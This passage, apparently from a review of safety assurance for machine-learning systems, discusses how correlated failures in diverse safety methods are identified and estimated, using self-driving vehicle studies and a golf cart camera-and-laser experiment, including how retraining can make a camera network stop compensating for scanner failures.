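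They describe the analysis as exploratory, and it rests on their judgement about each combination. They use "failure mode" to mean a condition that could disable several methods, so their table can help a developer list events that belong in γ. The table gives no probabilities, so it cannot supply a value for γ.

Bloomfield and colleagues study the same problem in self-driving vehicles from the perspective of assurance, which means assembling evidence that a system is safe enough to use. They recommend using diversity to reduce how much any single neural network must be trusted, and estimating failure correlation from experimental data where possible. They also consider some form of trusted checker essential to a high level of safety.

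An experimental golf cart showed why the evidence has to come from the assembled system. It used a camera to recognise obstacles and a laser scanner to detect anything in the camera's blind spot. In laboratory tests, the scanner sometimes missed an obstacle in that blind spot or measured its distance poorly, a problem that had not appeared in a fully virtual simulation.

Retraining can open such a gap in a system that previously had none. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a vehicle in which a camera network happens to compensate for one class of laser scanner failures. Retraining may improve the network on average but stop it compensating for those failures, so both fail on the same obstacles. They did not observe this in their vehicle, but found nothing to rule it out.
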